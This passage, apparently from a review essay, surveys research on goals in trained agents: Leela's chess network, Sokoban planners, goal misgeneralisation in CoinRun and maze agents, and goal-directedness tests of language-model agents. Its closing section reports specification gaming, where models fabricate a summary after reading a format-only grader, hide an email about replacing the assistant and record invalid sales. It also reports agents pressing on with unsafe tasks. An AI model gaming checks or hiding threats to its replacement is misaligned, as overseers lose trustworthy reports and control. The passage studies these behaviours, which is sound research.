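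The steering result supports their explanation, but slightly less strongly than the 71.7% suggests. In the general set, steering recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, but it also solved 34.4% of those that the network hadn't solved at any layer, where there was no sign of a solution for the safety preference to suppress. Some of the improvement probably comes from making the network more aggressive, which helps in puzzles because the answer is often a sacrifice. In ordinary games, most sacrifices are bad, so a layer that rejects them is useful.

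The training objective would have pushed the network towards the right answers to the forgotten puzzles if those positions had come up in training. The policy output learns to copy the search and was never trained to solve puzzles, but when Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on these positions, it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average, and that move came first in 99.4% of puzzles. The positions probably never came up in training, so the network applied a preference that works well in familiar positions to ones where it fails.

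### Two outputs that disagree

Sandmann and colleagues found that in 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's value output was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move the network chose.

The comparison favors the value output because it receives the board after the sacrifice, while the policy output selects a move from the board before the sacrifice. By playing the sacrifice, the researchers in effect carried out the first step of a search. The two outputs were therefore based on different positions, and some of the disagreement may disappear if someone compares them on the same position.

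Even so, it is hard to say what "the network's goal" would mean. If the goal is whatever the value output ranks highest, the network fails to pursue it in some puzzles, even though it can evaluate them correctly one move later. Defining the goal as whatever the policy output favours would include a preference for safety that sometimes makes the network lose. Neither output takes the other as an input, and the training formula doesn't require them to agree.

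In the forgotten puzzles, Leela's network plays the wrong move even though it usually evaluates the resulting positions correctly. This fits the patchwork reading of KataGo's failures better than the misjudgement reading, at least for a network playing without search.

Tree search connects the network's policy and value outputs. Suppose the policy output gives a quiet move a probability of 0.80 and a winning sacrifice 0.058. The quiet move has an average value of 0.30, and the search assigns untried moves a value of 0. If we use AlphaZero's selection formula with c set to 1 and ignore all other moves, the search spends 51 cycles on the quiet move before trying the sacrifice. It then runs the network on the position after the sacrifice. If the value output is +0.9, the sacrifice scores far above the quiet move, and the search keeps returning to it. If the sacrifice's probability had been 0.20,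 the search would have tried it after only 8 cycles.

Sandmann and colleagues found the same pattern in the full engine. Leela solved the forgotten puzzles with enough search, but it needed more search when it used the final layer's move probabilities than when it used the previous layer's. The final layer helped on puzzles that the network already solved. So the safety preference mostly slows the full engine in finding certain moves, but it determines the outcome of the game when the network plays without search.

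### Whether anyone has found a goal

A represented goal has to stand for an outcome and steer the engine's choices towards it. Jenner and colleagues found representations of future moves that steer the network's choice of move, but these stand for steps towards an outcome. We can know that a network represents "rook to h4" without knowing whether it also represents checkmate, or winning, as the reason for the move.

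The attention head that responds most strongly in mating lines comes a little closer to representing a goal, since its response depends on how a position will end. But it also works in some lines without a mate, and it seems to carry information between squares. Nobody has shown that it represents checkmate as something to aim for.

AlphaZero's concepts are another place to look. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, compared lines that AlphaZero's search preferred with alternatives that it rejected. They looked for a set of weights v that gives higher totals in the preferred line:

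v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(rejected)

where z is the list of activations at a given point in each line, and the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up. A set of weights that satisfies this across many positions is a candidate for a concept behind AlphaZero's plans. They also tested whether adding a concept's weights to the activations changed the network's play.

Schut and colleagues tested whether people could learn such concepts by giving four top grandmasters puzzles based on them. The grandmasters tried some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new ones. All four did better the second time. With so few players, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from learning particular concepts and how much from getting used to AlphaZero's style.

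Schut and colleagues assumed that winning was AlphaZero's final goal and treated the concepts as instrumental goals within its plans. Their method could find an instrumental goal, such as a certain kind of space or piece activity, but it wasn't designed to test whether the network represents winning.

The value output is the best candidate for a goal in the network. It is trained to predict the result of the game, and McGrath and colleagues could partly predict it from human concepts, with material dominating early in training and king safety and mobility becoming important later. But we lack evidence that it influences the policy output. A researcher could look for the activity in the shared layers that determines the value estimate, reverse it, and see whether the policy output shifts toward losing moves. If it did, the network would have something like a goal that a researcher could change,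 but if only the value estimate changed, the network would be predicting the result without using that prediction to choose moves.

Jenner doubts that such a goal exists in Leela. A network could look ahead using many chess-specific rules of thumb, without storing the aim of winning in any one place. His team didn't look for such a goal, and he writes in the forum post, "I don't think our results so far would have told us" whether Leela is trying to win or pursuing something that usually goes along with winning.

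Researchers have found representations of future moves in Leela's network, but nobody has found a representation of a goal there. The complete engine does have a goal in a modest sense, which is the rule its search uses to score finished games. But programmers wrote that rule by hand, so it is little evidence about whether training alone produces goals.

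## Inside puzzle and maze agents: learned plans and wrongly learned goals

A represented goal is hard to find in a chess program because the networks are large and winning isn't a place on the board. Some researchers therefore study smaller networks in games where a plan is a path across a grid and the target is a square. They can find where the network stores the path or the target, change that stored information, and see where the agent goes.

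In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small walled room. The player can't pull a box, so a single push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained an agent to solve Sokoban levels with four boxes. They gave it no planning procedure, and nothing in its design simulates the game or lists possible continuations. Its network is recurrent, meaning it carries a memory from one move to the next. The version that later researchers studied has three layers, which run three times before every move. Each layer's memory consists of 32 channels, each with one number per square.

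After a billion training steps, the agent solved 99% of new levels, compared with 96% for the next best network. It did nearly as well with seven boxes as with four. When Guez and colleagues made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels.

They judged planning by behaviour alone, somewhat as Dennett would. In their view, an agent that copes with unfamiliar layouts, learns from little data and improves with extra thinking time has many characteristics of a planner. But a large collection of rules of thumb might have the same characteristics, so later researchers looked inside the agents.

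### Thinking time and pacing

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of the agent, with only 1.29 million parameters. Giving it six extra thinking steps raised its success rate by 4.7%. They looked at the levels it solved only with the extra time. Without that time, the agent had pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early, which can block the way for the other boxes.

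The trained agent also gives itself extra thinking time by walking in a circle early in some levels, returning to where it started without touching a box. Each step loses 0.1 points and finishing a level earns 10, so five extra steps raise the expected score if they increase the chance of finishing by more than five percentage points.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the pacing gives the agent time to think. Making the agent stand still for six steps removed about 75% of the early cycles. When they replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent followed its original route for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also retrained the agent with an option to wait. The smaller they made the penalty for waiting, the more often the agent waited instead of walking in circles. Some cycles are probably accidents, but most seem to give the agent time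 to think.

Readers of Shah's post on coherence arguments had debated whether a game program could come to acquire extra computing power. The Sokoban agent does so modestly, using only legal moves, each of which gives it three more runs of its network. Training rewarded the better solutions that resulted. The agent needs no information about its computer to gain this extra computation.

### Reading and rewriting the plan

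In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes to read the agent's plan. For each square, one probe predicted which way the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for that square. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, the arrows first traced an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, then switched to a longer one.

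To test whether the agent uses these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route to the same result. The agent normally takes the short one. They edited the network's memory so that the probe would output "never" on the short route and, on the first square of the long route, the direction that leads along it. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, compared with how often it did so after random edits of similar size.

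| Layer edited | Agent's own path | Random edit | Path of a box | Random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results of the random edits varied widely, so the third layer gives the clearest evidence.

These levels were simple and specially built. In a 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues made similar edits in difficult standard levels and redirected a box 49.3% of the time. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without obviously trapping the box. Once they stopped editing, the agent usually worked out a better plan and followed it. The stored plan therefore influences the agent's moves, but the network keeps revising the plan to suit the puzzle, much as Stockfish recalculates after an opponent interferes.

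### How the network builds a path

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how the network computes its plan. Individual channels store the plan, so they didn't need probes to find it. A "right" channel, for example, has high values on the squares from which the agent will later push a box to the right. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 store such paths for the boxes or the agent.

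Suppose a box stands in an open row with a target four squares to its right. The agent has to push the box right four times, once from the box's starting square and once from each of the next three. In simplified form, the network starts by raising the "right" channel at both ends of this route, on the box's starting square and on the square just before the target, using weights that respond to boxes and targets.

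It then extends both pieces with kernels. A kernel is a small grid of weights used to calculate a square's new value from the old values around it. One kernel spreads a high value in the "right" channel one square further right, and another spreads it one square further left. After one extension each, the two pieces meet. Other kernels pass activity between the channels for different directions, which lets a path turn a corner. These kernels have smaller weights, so a path tends to run straight until something blocks it.

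Obstacles produce negative values in the path channels, which stop a path from growing through a wall. If a path has already reached a dead end, the kernels that extended it also spread the negative values back along it. This lowers the path's values, and a path that branches off earlier can replace it.

Sometimes two good routes leave the same square in different directions. The channels for those directions suppress each other, so the one with the slightly higher value soon shuts off the other. This suppression affects only plans for roughly the next ten moves. The network holds later plans in separate long-term channels, which it needs when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions.

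Finally, the network copies the box's path into channels for the agent's movements, shifted to the squares where the agent must stand to push it. Another group of channels picks out the move for the agent's current square.

Taufeeque and colleagues checked this account by interfering with each part.

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Erase what the 59 path channels remember from the previous step | Success rate fell by 57.6% |
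| Erase the same for 37 path channels chosen at random | Success rate fell by 41.3% |
| Erase the same for the 37 other channels | Success rate fell by 10.5% |
| Edit the box-path channels to call for a different move | Agent made that move 86.3% of the time |
| Edit the channels that hold the next move | Agent made that move about 99% of the time |
| Turn negative values beside a path positive | Path kept its strength in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones |
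| Cut the links between the "down" and "right" channels in a level with two equal routes | Both routes stayed active |
| Multiply the kernels that maintain the memory by 1.2 | Agent solved zigzag levels up to 25 squares across, instead of 15 |

The last intervention tests the account well because it fixed a failure that the account explains. The network trained on boards ten squares across, and its path values fade over longer distances. Stronger kernels make the values reach further, but multiplying the kernels by 1.4 was too much on one 40-by-40 level, where the plan got stuck in a loop.

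The account is incomplete. Twenty-one channels have no clear meaning, and Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain how the agent switches between boxes, or why a slight change to an obstacle sometimes changes the whole plan. But they found the same main parts in four more networks they trained independently.

### What the Sokoban agent aims at

In 2024, the group tentatively concluded that the network didn't compare rival plans. The later work shows that it can compare them, since two routes can exist side by side until one suppresses the other. Comparing several lines counts as search by the standard Jenner and colleagues used for Leela.

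When the network compares routes, it tends to settle on whichever connects to the target first. Taufeeque and colleagues wrote two unfinished routes into its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The agent chose the longer one. When they left the longer route three squares short, the agent chose the shorter one. Every step costs points, so the agent should prefer short routes, and it usually takes them. Nothing in the stored plan measures length, but each extension adds one square, so the shortest route normally connects first.

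Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the agent is a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. The evidence for the reasoning is strong, while the evidence for a goal is good but less direct. Eight channels mainly mark where the targets are, and the network builds paths backwards from the targets, so it has a representation of an outcome that guides its choices. That is closer to a represented goal than anything researchers have found in Leela's network. But Taufeeque and colleagues' main interventions changed the paths, not the targets. A more direct test would make the eight channels mark an empty square as a target and see whether the agent pushes a box there.

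### The coin at the end of the level

In Sokoban, training and tests both reward the agent for putting boxes on targets. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) instead used tests that separated two goals that had always gone together in training. It showed that an agent can stay competent in a new setting but pursue something other than what its designers rewarded, which is called goal misgeneralisation. The agents are primitive compared with current ones, but the experiments are still the standard examples.

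CoinRun is a platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles.

The reward was correct, unlike the one in CoastRunners. But in every training level, running right and going for the coin earned the same 10 points, so the reward did not favor learning one over the other.

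Counting how often the agent gets the coin can hide this failure. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper that repeats the experiment, reports that the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent that ignores coins got it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in its path. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

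More varied training largely fixes the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did much better when they placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coin over the last 20% of the level was enough to make the agent go for the coin wherever it was.

The agent's policy and value outputs had also learned different things. The value output was highest near the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. If the policy pursued whatever the value output rated highest, the agent would have stopped at the wall. Leela's two outputs also disagree in some puzzles, but its value output is usually right in those cases, whereas neither of the CoinRun agent's outputs had learned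 to value the coin.

In another of the paper's games, an agent treated an instrumental sub-goal as the goal. A chess engine with the same fault would keep its queen even when giving it up led to checkmate. The agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

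These experiments show that an agent can be skilful without having the intended goal. They don't show that the agent plans, and Langosco and colleagues say they did not demonstrate mesa-optimisation. The CoinRun agent may have no representation of the end of the level and simply tend to move right.

A high score for goal-directedness doesn't rule out this kind of failure either. Langosco and colleagues applied Orseau's comparison of agents with devices to simulated paths through a grid. Paths that led reliably to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of coming from an agent, the same as paths that led to its new location.

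### Redirecting the maze agent

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked inside another agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained. The agent controls a mouse in a maze that contains cheese. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five area at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

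The maze's layout partly determines whether the mouse goes to the cheese or to the top-right corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the two separated, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A formula using three distances predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after Mini and colleagues accounted for the walking distance. Cheese just behind a wall therefore attracts the mouse more than cheese that is the same walking distance away but farther in a straight line.

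About halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 channels, out of 128, with high values around the location of the cheese. They replaced these channels' values with those from another maze. The network's most likely move at the point where the routes separated changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place.

They then chose a location and set the number for it in one of these channels to a high value, changing just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers. The mouse often went there and ignored the real cheese. Locations near the usual route to the top right worked best, and some didn't work at all. Editing all 11 channels worked only slightly better. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in other ways.

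Mini and colleagues may have changed only where the network detects cheese, not the mouse's goal. Another of their experiments supports this. They recorded how the activations change when cheese is present and subtracted that difference. The mouse then tended to ignore the cheese, and they note that the effect was often the same as if the network couldn't perceive it. Adding the difference did not make the mouse seek cheese more. By contrast, reversing the score for checkmate in a chess engine that uses search makes the engine pursue a different outcome on the same board.

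On either interpretation, the channels represent a location and help steer the mouse towards it. So the network represents the target its designers intended, yet the mouse often goes somewhere else. The CoinRun agent is skilful but ignores the intended target, while the Sokoban agent plans towards the intended target without keeping track of the length of its route. Evidence that an agent plans well or represents a target therefore isn't evidence that it will pursue what its designers wanted.

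### Predicting which goal an agent learns

More recently, Brown and Young (2026) studied whether researchers can predict what an agent will pursue in unfamiliar settings. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, they trained 108 agents to reach objects of a certain colour and shape in small mazes, training most agents first on one object and then on another. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

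They tested whether each agent's choices fit a single set of scores, with

probability of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A's score is one point above B's, and B's is one point above C's, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the other pairs.

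The agents were fairly consistent about pairs they had never seen, though nothing in training required this, so their behaviour in new settings was orderly enough to predict. This doesn't mean that training gave them a deeper aim, because a network that approaches whatever looks most like its training object would also be fairly consistent.

Shape usually mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second. When the two training objects shared a feature, the agent learned to value that feature more and the second object's new feature less. Reversing the order of training could therefore change the agent's preferences. Some of this may depend on details of the network and the game. In an earlier maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose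 the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tries to prevent the problem by changing which levels an agent trains on. Suppose the coin is out of place in one training level in a thousand. An agent that always runs right loses at most 0.1% of the average reward, so ordinary training does little to correct it. In that one level, however, its regret (the best possible reward minus the reward it gets) can be the full value of the coin, so training that concentrates on high-regret levels will keep returning to it. The paper proves that an agent can still learn the wrong goal if training only comes close to maximising the average reward, but not if it minimises the largest expected regret. In grid worlds, regret-based methods were more robust than training on random levels, though they didn't always find the policy that the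 proof describes.

### How far this carries to superhuman engines

The Sokoban agent shows that a network can learn to plan without having a planning procedure built in. Researchers have found that Leela's network also represents future moves, and the Sokoban result makes it more plausible that that network does some planning too. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a non-recurrent network and in a small version of Pac-Man, so the result doesn't depend entirely on one design or one game.

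The particular mechanism is less likely to carry over to chess. The Sokoban network builds its path backwards from targets marked on the board, but no square on a chessboard shows where checkmate will happen. Sokoban also has no opponent, so a plan can be a single path, whereas a chess plan has to allow for different replies. And because Leela's network is a transformer, it doesn't have to extend a path square by square.

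The lesson from CoinRun applies more directly, because it depends on the training data and not on the size of the network. Self-play gives an engine some protection. Its games vary widely, and players with more material often lose, so a chess network has many chances to learn that material isn't the goal. The risk is greater with features that almost always accompany winning, such as, presumably, an enormous lead in territory in Go. When KataGo without search passed too early, it behaved much like a CoinRun agent that runs to the end of the level after someone has moved the coin.

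KataGo's search can correct such a mistake, but the CoinRun agent has no similar mechanism. Its reward is used only in training, and no part of the finished agent checks whether it has the coin.

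## Language-model agents: competence and goal-directedness measured apart

A language model is a neural network that writes text one word or part of a word at a time. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to a program that runs the commands it writes and sends back the results. The model then writes its next step. Depending on the commands available, the agent can read files, run code, send emails or click through web pages.

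Language-model agents are the natural comparison with game engines because they lack the limits that prevent engines from providing evidence about goals beyond the game. A language model has learned from text about computers, opponents, off-switches and other language models, and with access to a command line, it can do much more than make legal moves.

Stockfish's programmers wrote its objective into the search, whereas the user of a language-model agent usually states the goal in the instructions and can change it by rewriting a sentence.

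### How much of its ability a model uses

Like other measures based only on results, MEG can't separate an agent that lacks skill from one that makes little effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, deal with this by asking how fully a model uses the abilities it has towards a goal that its instructions specify. Their score is

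goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result at full ability − random result)

where each result is an average over many attempts. A model that acts at random scores 0, and one that makes full use of its abilities scores 1.

Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and random pairs average 15 cm. One model could average 17.5 cm if it measured the blocks as carefully as it can, but its towers average 17 cm. It gains 2 cm over random pairs out of a possible 2.5 cm, so it scores 0.8. Another model measures so poorly that it could average only 16 cm even at its most careful. It does average 16 cm, so it scores 1, although its towers are shorter.

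To estimate how well each model would do if it used its full ability, Everitt and colleagues tested it on the parts of the task separately. They asked it to find the height of a single block and recorded its errors. Then they simulated 10,000 towers built by a player who made errors of that size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest.

Each block was between 5 and 10 cm tall, each measurement was typically off by about 10%, and the model could measure as often as it liked. Besides the tall tower, three tasks involved dividing the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In the simplest, the model knew the heights and only had to name the best division. In another, it also had to build the towers, while one action in five went wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupted it. In the hardest, the heights were also unknown.

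In March and April 2025, the researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all far weaker than current ones. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, particularly when they had to gather information. Every model measured each block fewer times when finding its height was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, went ahead without them, and built a poor tower.

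Everitt and colleagues tested whether models do worse on a larger task simply because the conversation is longer. They led the Gemini models through the parts one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task, so length was not the main problem.

The goal-directedness score often differed from performance. OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a tower to order, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan it, which lowered their scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash made mistakes on the same task but came close to the best result their abilities allowed. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and also when the researchers made a half-built tower collapse to see which models would start over. Encouragement helped a little. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better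 towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it stayed far below its full ability.

So a model's competence at the parts of a task is a poor guide to how much of that competence it will apply. But a low score doesn't show that the model has no goals. Developers may have trained these models to finish quickly and answer briefly, and a model that has learned this will take too few measurements. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only pursuit of the goal in the instructions. Their method also assumes that a model uses its full ability on a short task, which may not always be true.

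An engine can show little of this kind of gap. If the host program sets Stockfish to examine a million positions, Stockfish examines about a million, even in a dull game.

Weak models can also be persistent. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested agents that operate a computer on tasks where they should put feasibility, safety or reliability ahead of finishing. On average, the agents showed an intention to continue anyway in 80.8% of cases. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-11B, did so in 84.4% and 88.8% of cases but completed the undesired task in only 21.1% and 17.7%. This is compatible with the careless measuring that Everitt and colleagues found, since a model can put little effort into a task and still never question whether to do it. But such persistence is weak evidence of a goal, because a model that fails to notice a problem will also continue.

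### A map of the goal inside a grid-world agent

Everitt and colleagues observed only their models' behaviour. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) also examined a model's internal representations in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, using OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B. The agent received a grid drawn in text characters, showing walls, its own position and a goal square. It had to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, reasoning in writing before each move.

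The agent chose a best move 97.3% of the time on grids seven squares across and 78.7% on grids fifteen squares across. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. In every trial where a locked door blocked the way, the agent completed the instrumental sub-goal of fetching the key and then reached the goal.

Then the researchers removed the door and left the key. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of trials, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When a maze had two equally short routes and a useless key lay on one of them, the agent picked up the key 67.3% of the time. Langosco and colleagues' chest-opening agent collected useless keys because keys had always been valuable in its training. Arghal and colleagues suspect a similar cause, because keys usually signal progress in text about games. But their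 instructions also explained in detail how keys open doors, which may have been enough to make the key seem relevant.

To find out what the model represented, the researchers trained a probe to predict what was at a given square from the model's activations just before it began to reason. The probe was correct about 70% of the time overall, and 75.7% of the time on grids eleven squares across. A probe that could only compute weighted sums was correct 39.1% of the time on the same grids. The model therefore doesn't store the map in a simple form, and the more powerful probe may be computing part of the map itself.

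The map was blurry. The probe nearly always marked the goal square as the goal, but it also marked neighbouring squares and missed many walls. Its best single guess of the goal's location was less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids.

After the model finished reasoning, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%, while a separate probe's accuracy on the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. The move probe predicted ten moves at once. Before the reasoning, it got all of the first five right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. This is some evidence of a plan, but a probe could also beat random guessing by learning that the agent tends to keep going in the same direction.

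Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best moves at each step, both on the real grid and on the grid that the probe had decoded. The agent's moves were optimal on the decoded grid 82.5% of the time. Of the moves that were suboptimal on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded one, though some of these must have matched by luck. They conclude that many of the agent's failures come from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The misjudgement reading explains KataGo's lost rings in a similar way.

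Their other figures make this less convincing. In almost every condition, the real grid predicted the agent's moves better than the decoded grid did. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded grid, 86.6% were right on the real one for the smallest grids and 61.1% for the largest. The agent was evidently using information that the probe had missed. One likely reason is that the probe decoded the grid before the agent had reasoned about it, and the agent still had the real grid in its instructions. In the most maze-like grids, only 37.4% of the wrong moves fitted the decoded grid, so most of those failures have some other cause.

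When Arghal and colleagues counted several likely positions for the agent and the goal instead of one, the map accounted for more of the agent's moves than the real grid did. But counting several positions is a looser standard, and almost any map would do better under it.

They also tried activation patching, using pairs of grids in which the agent or the goal had moved. Replacing the activations in a single layer never changed the agent's move in 456 attempts. Replacing them in every layer at once, at the right places in the text, did change the move, but doing this to the text that describes the grid is close to giving the model a different grid. The model represents roughly where the goal is, but nobody has shown that this representation steers its choices, as it must to count as a represented goal. Mini and colleagues had more success redirecting their much smaller maze agent.

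### Consistent and inconsistent errors

An agent can miss its target because it is pursuing a different one, or because it isn't pursuing anything consistently. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) suspected that more intelligent systems tend to be less consistent, and tested the idea with a small survey of scientists. Four of them listed 60 machine-learning models, organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five ranked the list by intelligence, and another six ranked it by coherence. The entities ranked as more intelligent were generally ranked as less coherent, and this held among living creatures, machines and institutions.

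The judges largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence. The coherence question combined several criteria, including whether a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour and whether the entity undermines itself. A person with twenty interests may do badly by the first standard without undermining any of them, while a chess engine would presumably do very well by both. Sohl-Dickstein says that intelligent behaviour may look incoherent just because it is harder to understand. He adds that an entity could become less coherent and still get better at reaching its goals if its abilities grew fast enough.

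The survey measured opinions. Sohl-Dickstein later joined a group that set out to measure the behaviour of models directly. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same question at least 30 times and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, so it captures mistakes the model makes consistently. Variance is how much individual answers differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

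An answer to a multiple-choice question with four options can be written as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. The error is the squared distance between these numbers and the correct answer written the same way.

| Model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong answer | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Right half the time, otherwise always the same wrong answer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
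| Right 90% of the time, otherwise always the same wrong answer | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| Random guesses | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks, and questions about safety. The more a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more of its error came from variance. In one extreme example, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers almost every time they asked it a question about being disconnected.

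Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain this result. To control for it, the researchers split the answers to each question at the median length. The longer answers were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

The results for model size were mixed. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and slightly less consistent on the hardest ones, with a lot of noise. The Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but the Llama 3 models did not on the hardest general-knowledge questions.

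In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance. They take this to mean that the networks learn the right target sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably. They expect failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal.

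A forum post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that the measure has little to do with the usual meaning of incoherence, because a model could have tiny errors, nearly all from variance, and still be extremely good at pursuing its goals. The post also argues that the small networks' bias came from a lack of ability, not from aiming at the wrong target, and that in most of the experiments the consistency of errors increased or stayed the same as models grew. In a reply, one of the researchers agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency". In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between incoherence and model intelligence as inconsistent and the effect of longer reasoning as their most robust finding.

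The third row of the table shows another problem. If the wrong answer stands for sabotaging a project, a model that sabotages one project in ten, always in the same way and for the same purpose, would have an error-incoherence of 0.9, even though its sabotage could be perfectly goal-directed. This doesn't easily explain the finding about reasoning length, since the models were wrong more often on the questions they reasoned about longest. But a high score can't rule out a goal that the model acts on only occasionally.

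Consistent errors aren't proof of a wrong goal either, since KataGo's repeated losses to the cyclic adversary probably come from misjudgement.

Hägele and colleagues make an important exception for badly chosen training objectives, which they think played little part in their tests. If training rewards the wrong thing, more capable models will be better at pursuing it, and this part of the bias may dominate as the other errors shrink.

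### Gaming the task

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) studied this behaviour, known as specification gaming, in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. They built eight settings where a model can score well by doing something that its developers or users don't want. A language model can read how its work will be scored, whereas the agent steering the boat in CoastRunners had to find the lagoon by trial and error.

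| Setting | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Withholding a link for rating the service more often from angry customers than from friendly ones |
| Data entry | Making up an answer to a task whose description is missing |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that suggests replacing the assistant |
| Sales | Recording an invalid sale to reach a quota |
| Easy coding problems | Passing every test, including one that demands a wrong output |
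| Hard coding problems | The same, with harder problems |
| Multiple choice, score revealed | Choosing a wrong answer that will reportedly score highly |
| Multiple choice between two actions | Choosing a misaligned action because it earns a high reward |

In one run of the data-entry setting, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to summarise an article, but the file was empty. It opened the scoring program, saw that the program checked only the format of the answers, and invented a summary.

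All the leading models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested gamed the task at least sometimes in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 least often. In the email setting, which comes closest to an engine protecting itself from being switched off, the assistant handles an email about replacing it. To check that a model wasn't simply ignoring such emails, the researchers also gave it one about replacing the user's Slack assistant, and counted only the difference between its responses. Average rates were highest on the easy coding problems, the multiple-choice questions with a revealed score, and the sales task. In those settings the target is more or less explicit, whereas an email assistant has to work out that the proposed replacement threatens it.

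### Whether competence or training is responsible

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had trained the second model from the first using reinforcement learning on reasoning, which rewards correct answers to problems in areas such as mathematics and programming. In every pair, the second model gamed the tasks more often, by between 32% and 170% in relative terms. A 170% increase would raise a rate of 10% to 27%.

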